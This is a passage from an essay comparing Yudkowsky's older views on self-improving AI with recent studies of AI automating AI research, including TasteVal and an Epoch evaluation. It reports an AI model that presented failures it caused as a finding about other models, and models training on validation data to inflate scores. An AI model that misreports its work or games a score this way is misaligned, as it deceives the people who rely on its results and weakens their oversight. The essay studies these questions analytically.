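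Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. In a typical failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. But Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Failure on all the remaining tasks therefore somewhat understates what the models can do. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reads the early evidence as showing that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

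### One program or a line of successors

The post imagined one AI that understands its own design and rewrites itself down to the machine code. Current models help people build the next model. A model that plans experiments does not change its own design as it works, and its discoveries take effect only in a successor, after more experiments and a long training run. In the terms of the 2013 report, these returns resemble the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile, because they could be large enough to sustain growth and still arrive slowly.

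The protected level still exists within one generation of models, but it is eroding across generations because each model does part of the research that produces its replacement. This is the feedback the post described, with people and training time in the loop. It is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that the structure of optimization is changing than for his picture of a single program racing ahead.

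Yudkowsky's expectation that an AI would stay inert if it did not understand its own algorithms is the part of the post that fits current practice least well. The models in TasteVal made progress mostly by adjusting known methods and checking the score. They also have some ability to predict results. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best closed about half the gap between a baseline that assumed no change and the limit set by random noise. AI systems currently do AI research through a mixture of trial and insight, without a theory of intelligence.

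### Targets that come out of training

Yudkowsky notes in the 2013 report that whether an AI's great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. His writings around 2008 usually treat those goals as a utility function that programmers put in. Developers of current models don't write such a function. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well in training, and the model's tendencies result from that process. Nobody can determine the target by inspecting the finished model or correct it by editing a line of code.

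Building a successor also differs from rewriting oneself. A program with an explicit goal could copy it into its next version, but a new model goes through its own training, so a good target in one generation does not automatically pass to the next. Developers do get another chance to correct a bad target if they still control the training.

Yudkowsky now rests much of his case on how training works. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems they do not understand, and that the preferences that emerge need not match what the training rewarded. They again compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods carried energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories. Pope had rejected this use of evolution two years earlier. He argued that evolution left each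 brain to learn without supervision, while developers can directly shape what a model learns. He expects their methods to mostly keep working through sudden gains in ability.

TasteVal provides a little evidence on whether models keep to the target their developers intend. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for scores that models had earned by forbidden means. The most common violation was training on the validation data, the examples set aside for checking progress. Such a submission can rank high on the measured score and low on what the task's designers wanted. This is the same separation of power from target that follows from the definition of optimization. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn credit this partly to careful prompts and to tasks that left little room for cheating, so the result is stronger evidence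 about closely supervised models than about how they would behave with more freedom.

TasteVal includes modeling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts among its subjects. So some of the experiments that AI can now choose better than experts concern how another model should behave. If labs give AI more of this work, a fault in one model's target could pass to its successor through training that the first model helped design.
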